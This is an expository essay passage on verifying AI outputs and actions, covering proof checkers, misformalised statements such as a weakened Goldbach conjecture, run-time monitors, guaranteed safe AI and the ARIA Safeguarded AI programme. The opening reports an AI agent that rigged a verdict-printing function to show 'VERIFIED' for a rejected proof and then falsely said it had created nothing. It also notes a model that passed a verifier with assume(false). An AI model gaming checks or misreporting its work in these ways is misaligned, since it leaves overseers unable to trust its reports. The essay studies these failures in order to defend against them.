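A correct checker doesn't help if other code misreports its verdict. In one of Philipp's tests, an agent trying to deceive the system changed the function that prints the result, so that it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. In its final report, the agent said it had created nothing. The modified program still passed verification, because the proof covered how the checker reaches its verdict but not the text it prints. Philipp then added a check that blocks any change to the files containing such functions.

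### Assumptions added to a proof

In the verifier Verus, the line `assume(false)` makes everything after it provable, because anything follows from a false assumption. Philipp cites an earlier project, AlphaVerus, in which a model learned to pass the verifier this way. In another project, AutoVerus, the developers' filter rejected 12% of the model's proposed proofs as unsafe.

Searching the text for forbidden commands is an unreliable defence. The tool Philipp used missed an `assume(false)` in a file with an unusual extension and another forbidden command split across two lines. Lean's list of axioms is a better defence, because Lean builds it from the finished proof. But a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it, and a malicious program could tamper with Lean's record of what the kernel has accepted.

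A tool called Comparator addresses this. A person first writes or reads a *challenge file*, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then rechecks the AI system's proof separately and tests whether it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. noze reports that OpenAI's August repository supports this kind of rechecking and uses `sorry` only in the challenge files.

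### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers can't detect that a formal statement differs from what people meant. Suppose someone states Goldbach's conjecture in Lean but lets the primes be integers instead of natural numbers. Mathlib's general definition of "prime" counts −3 as a prime integer, so 98 = 101 + (−3) would be an acceptable sum. The statement looks right but is weaker than Goldbach's conjecture, so a proof of it wouldn't settle the conjecture.

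Such mistakes are common even in collections that researchers use to test AI systems. In 2025 Azim Ospanov and colleagues examined miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems with formal versions. They found that the formal and informal statements differed for more than half of the problems, and that the formal version was sometimes simpler. They also tested systems that had to translate each problem before proving it, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original problem. The best combination of translator and prover solved about 36%, although researchers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. After they corrected the statements, the best result rose to 70%.

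The rate could be higher or lower in research mathematics, most of which is much harder to state than these problems but may also get more scrutiny. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's public library of open problems in Lean, relies on such scrutiny, and its Reservoir page encourages readers to report and fix incorrect formal statements.

Solvers make similar mistakes. One called Sundance ignores commands that withdraw an earlier assumption, so it can answer "unsatisfiable" because of an assumption that no longer applies. It can then supply a valid proof for a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp's checkers avoid this by reading the original problem directly.

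The usual remedy in mathematics is for experts to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, while the kernel checks the proof. For p_nonneg, this means reading two lines. For a theorem about fluids, they also have to check the definitions of a solution, smoothness and the forces involved. Definitions from mathlib are safer than new ones because many people have used them and would probably have noticed any unexpected consequences.

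### Formal proofs that differ from the written ones

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. This happened on a small scale in the first example in this section, where Lean accepted a proof of the theorem even though the user's own argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found such differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of an equation's solution in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of the input function. The corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean code reach their bounds by summing different infinite series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

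This doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem. Anders Hansen, one of the three mathematicians, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians who want to use the paper's stronger version of the lemma can't rely on the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and recommend that it go through the same peer review as any other.

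They also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. People may still be able to check a particular translation. Authors can avoid part of the problem by starting from the Lean proof and writing an explanation of it, with each lemma in the text linked to its formal version. Readers would still have to compare the explanation with the proof, but could do so one statement at a time.

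## From checked outputs to safe actions

A wrong proof does no damage before it is checked, but a program that deletes the wrong file may destroy it permanently. To prevent harmful actions, a check has to happen after the program requests an action and before the action is carried out. A *run-time monitor* is a program that inspects each action another program proposes and can block that action.

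### Guarding a folder

The file manager from earlier is allowed to delete files in only one folder. No program can decide, for every file manager, whether it will ever delete a file outside that folder. But the owner can set up the computer so that the file manager has to send each deletion request to a monitor. The monitor checks where the file is and deletes it only if it is in the permitted folder.

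Every deletion now goes through the monitor, which deletes only files in the folder, so no forbidden deletion can happen. This proof doesn't depend on the file manager's code. It covers even the file manager that tries to delete a forbidden file if the Goldbach program halts, so the owner doesn't have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

The owner still can't tell whether the file manager will ever request a forbidden deletion. But the owner can easily predict that the file manager and the monitor will be safe together, because any file manager combined with the monitor is safe. The containment theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns a controller that must decide before the run begins.

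Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), give the example of a program that must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which the computer needs to start up. A monitor enforces this by intervening when the program is about to write there. They point out that monitors usually slow programs down and may discover a problem late. For example, a file manager might move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. If the monitor refuses the deletion, the owner is left with two copies. Analyzing the program before running it would have avoided this, if that was possible.

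### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. He showed that the policy must meet three conditions:

- We can judge each run by itself, without knowing what the program would have done in other circumstances.
- Once a run breaks the policy, nothing that happens later can make up for it.
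- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

These conditions follow from the fact that the monitor sees only one run, and only the part that has already happened. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't rely on a later step to repair a bad one. Suppose a bank's program moves £100 by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another, and the policy is that the combined balance must never change. Between the two steps the balance is £100 too low, so the monitor has to block the withdrawal. A more powerful monitor could delay the withdrawal until the program requests the deposit, then carry out both together.

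Computer scientists call policies that meet all three conditions *safety properties*. The term also covers policies unrelated to harm, such as "never prints the letter Q".

A monitor can remember earlier steps. One of Schneider's examples is a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| Has the program read a file? | Request | Monitor's response |
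|---|---|---|
| no | send a message | allow |
| no | read a file | allow, and change the state to "yes" |
| yes | read a file | allow |
| yes | send a message | stop the program |

Several monitors can also run side by side, in which case they enforce all of their policies at once.

Hamlen and his co-authors connected these results to computability. If we can test any finite part of a run against a policy, then "this program always obeys the policy" is a never claim, so no number of runs can confirm it. But a monitor only has to test whether the next step would break the policy, which is decidable even when the never claim isn't.

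Hamlen and colleagues also showed that Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For a policy to count as enforced, the program and its monitor together must obey it, so the monitor has to detect a violation while it still has an acceptable response. For example, a monitor that can only stop a program is useless if that program runs a pacemaker and must never stop.

### Promises and secrets

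A monitor cannot enforce a promise that something will eventually happen. Suppose an online seller promises that every customer who pays will eventually receive their goods. However long a customer has waited, the goods could still arrive tomorrow, so the seller's program never reaches a step at which it has definitely broken the promise. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a customer has paid, allows the seller's program to do nothing except deliver. But the program can still stop without delivering.

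A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a late delivery is a definite violation. A monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program. Schneider notes that the policy becomes enforceable if the deadline is a number of program steps instead of seconds. The monitor can then prevent a violation by stopping the program before it reaches that number, but the customer still doesn't get the delivery.

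A monitor also can't enforce limits on the flow of information, but for a different reason. Suppose an office assistant program can read a list of planned redundancies and must not reveal anything about it. Each day the program writes "Good morning" to a colleague if Anna's name is on the list, and "Hello" if it isn't. A monitor that sees "Good morning" can't tell whether it is a coded message or a polite greeting. The leak depends on what the program *would* have written if the list had been different, which the run doesn't show.

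A monitor can enforce a stricter policy, such as forbidding all messages after the program reads the list, but this also blocks harmless ones. Another solution is to change the information the program receives. Hamlen and his co-authors imagine a secret file whose existence a program must not reveal. The policy requires the program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. No monitor can enforce this, and whether a program obeys it isn't even a never claim. Yet administrators can enforce it without finding out whether the program would react to the file. They alter the program so that every list of files it receives leaves out the secret one, which prevents any reaction to the file and doesn't change the behavior of a program that would have ignored it.

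### Conditions for relying on a monitor

For an AI agent that acts in the world, a monitor gives strong protection under these conditions:

- The monitor can test each action for the relevant harm when the agent proposes it.
- Blocking the action is itself safe.
- The harm doesn't arise only from later consequences, or from a combination of actions that the monitor permits one by one.

The test has to cover every way of doing the harm. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that a policy on sending must cover them all. A file manager that is forbidden to delete a file might still overwrite it with blanks. The agent must also be unable to change or bypass the monitor.

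If an action is hard to test, the agent can sometimes do most of the work of showing that it complies with a policy, by supplying a certificate before acting. Gabbay contrasts certificates with signatures and logs. A signature shows who requested an action, and a log helps people reconstruct it afterwards, but neither establishes beforehand that the action complies.

A monitor with memory can block harmful combinations of actions that someone has thought of. For example, it can record that an agent copied a confidential file into a shared folder, and then block the agent from making that folder public. But if two agents have separate monitors, one agent could copy the file and the other could publish the folder, without either monitor recording both actions.

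### A bank transfer, a drug and a piece of advice

Bank transfers meet the conditions fairly well. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and may send at most £1,000 a day to payees the company hasn't approved. The monitor keeps a running total of these payments. If the agent requests transfers of £400, £450 and £300 to such payees in one day, the monitor allows the first two and blocks the last, which would bring the total to £1,150. The agent can't get around the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones, because the total is the same.

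Blocking a transfer is usually safe because someone can make it later, although a late payment may incur a penalty. The main weakness is that the company wants to prevent fraud, and a transfer request doesn't show whether the payee is honest. If an employee has approved a fraudster, the monitor will let the payments through. The limit still helps by capping the daily loss to payees nobody has approved.

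A drug design is harder to test. Suppose an AI system proposes a new molecule as a treatment. Software can compare the molecule with lists of banned or known toxic substances, but whether it will harm patients depends on biology that nobody can fully calculate. Any harm also comes later, when people take the drug. But it is normally safe to hold the design back while people test it, because a design can't hurt anyone until someone makes the molecule.

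The check therefore has to include experiments, starting in the laboratory and moving to small and then larger trials. These experiments do check outputs, but they are slow and their conclusions are statistical. If none of 3,000 trial participants has a particular side effect, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people like them would have it. The trial may also miss harms that take decades to appear.

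Persuasive advice meets the conditions least well. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lend their savings to a friend. A monitor could check the facts in the answer, but even an accurate answer can mislead by leaving things out. Whether it is manipulative depends on how it affects this person, who may act on it weeks later. Many remarks that are harmless on their own could, over several months, persuade someone to give up their savings. Blocking an answer isn't always safe either, because someone who asks about chest pain may need one at once.

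Checking the text may be too hard even for harms that we can define. In 2025, Sarah Ball and her co-authors proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models' outputs cannot be filtered efficiently.

### Proofs before actions

A program doesn't need a monitor if we can prove beforehand that it obeys the policy. Schneider mentions *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program.

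In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed controlling powerful AI systems this way. The systems would have to prove that they meet requirements set by people, and simple checkers would verify the proofs. As with Lean's kernel, people wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote a proof, even if it was much more capable than they are. Tegmark and Omohundro called this approach the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

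The verification competitions show that large neural networks are poor candidates for such proofs. AI could instead help turn what a network has learned into an ordinary program. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method converted the network into Python code that did the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, not just those from training. Tegmark called this a toy example. It shows that the approach can work when a short, exact algorithm exists, but there may be no such algorithm for giving good advice.

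Tegmark also suggested making it illegal to build AGI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports only the demand for quantitative bounds, because the evidence for a drug's safety comes from trials, not proofs.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are among the co-authors. Each approach has three components:

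- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a greenhouse, and the specification is that the temperature never exceeds 30°C. In the world model, the heater raises the temperature by at most 0.5°C per minute, the temperature doesn't rise when the heater is off, and the thermometer is accurate to within 0.2°C. Each minute, the system may run the heater only if the thermometer shows 29.3°C or less. The true temperature is then at most 29.5°C, so after a minute of heating it is at most 30°C. If the greenhouse starts at or below 30°C, it therefore never gets hotter than that.

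The proof needs only limits on what can happen in the greenhouse, not an exact model of it. The system can use any method to decide when to turn the heater on, as long as it keeps to the 29.3°C rule, which a simple monitor can enforce. But the guarantee fails if the world model is wrong. For example, the model might not account for a sunny day, when the greenhouse could reach 35°C with the heater off.

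### Can the models be good enough?

Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers several objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics she knows of.

Dickson argues that the real world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that many papers substantially overclaim, but does not oppose formal verification and thinks a young field should try a range of approaches.

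Agustín Martínez Suñe replies to Dickson that guaranteed safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm. This makes the approach more realistic, but it still needs a good world model. For example, we might use the failure rate of thermometers to prove that the greenhouse overheats with a probability of at most one in a million per year, but we couldn't rely on that limit if the model left out sunshine.

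Supporters can also reply that a model only has to be a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. We could add sunshine to the greenhouse model by assuming the strongest sunlight ever recorded, all day, every day. The proofs about Busy Beaver machines similarly covered configurations that a machine never reaches. But a model that allows for too much can make every useful action look dangerous. If all we can safely assume about a new molecule is that it may be toxic, the verifier will never approve a drug.

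Human psychology is an especially hard case. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of it, or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. Some supporters would allow a system to influence people's minds only by achieving goals those people agreed to beforehand. Someone would still have to define mathematically which influences count. For now, this objection seems right to me about persuasion, but much less convincing about applications such as greenhouses.

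Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that we will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The commenter likes the idea of monitoring for anomalies at run time, but says this would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. If the greenhouse warms up while the heater is off, a monitor can raise an alarm before the temperature reaches 30°C.

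Some supporters also misapply Gödel's completeness theorem when they claim that it guarantees a formal proof of every safety property a system has. The theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Suppose a file manager without a monitor runs the 215-state machine and deletes a forbidden file if the machine halts. If ZF is consistent, the file is safe, but ZF can't prove it. Designers can avoid such programs, so this is a minor problem for the proposal compared with the difficulty of modelling people.

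### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, is testing parts of this approach in a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple launched it, and Ammann is now its director. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in areas where mistakes have serious consequences. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann says the programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that provides verifiable guarantees.

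Most of that plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA cancelled the training of specialised systems and moved £18 million to the tools. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

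ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems to focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available. The gatekeeper in the original plan offers no protection against a model that anyone can run without it. In early December 2026, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

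The change of direction is only weak evidence for the critics. The reasons ARIA gave were the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement, not a failure to model the physical world. It let the first round of physical projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Still, the programme has moved to an area where world models are easier to write, because people design software and computer chips to follow exact rules.

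The evidence that verification works is also better there. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The work needed for such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes that AI agents can do most of it. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of ARIA's programme aims to help people write and examine them.

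Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 for showing what the tools can do was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that once travelled along dedicated wires. A firewall is a run-time monitor that inspects each message and admits or blocks it. A proof could establish that it admits messages only from approved senders. But if an attacker takes over an approved sender's computer, the firewall could still admit a command to shut down a power station.
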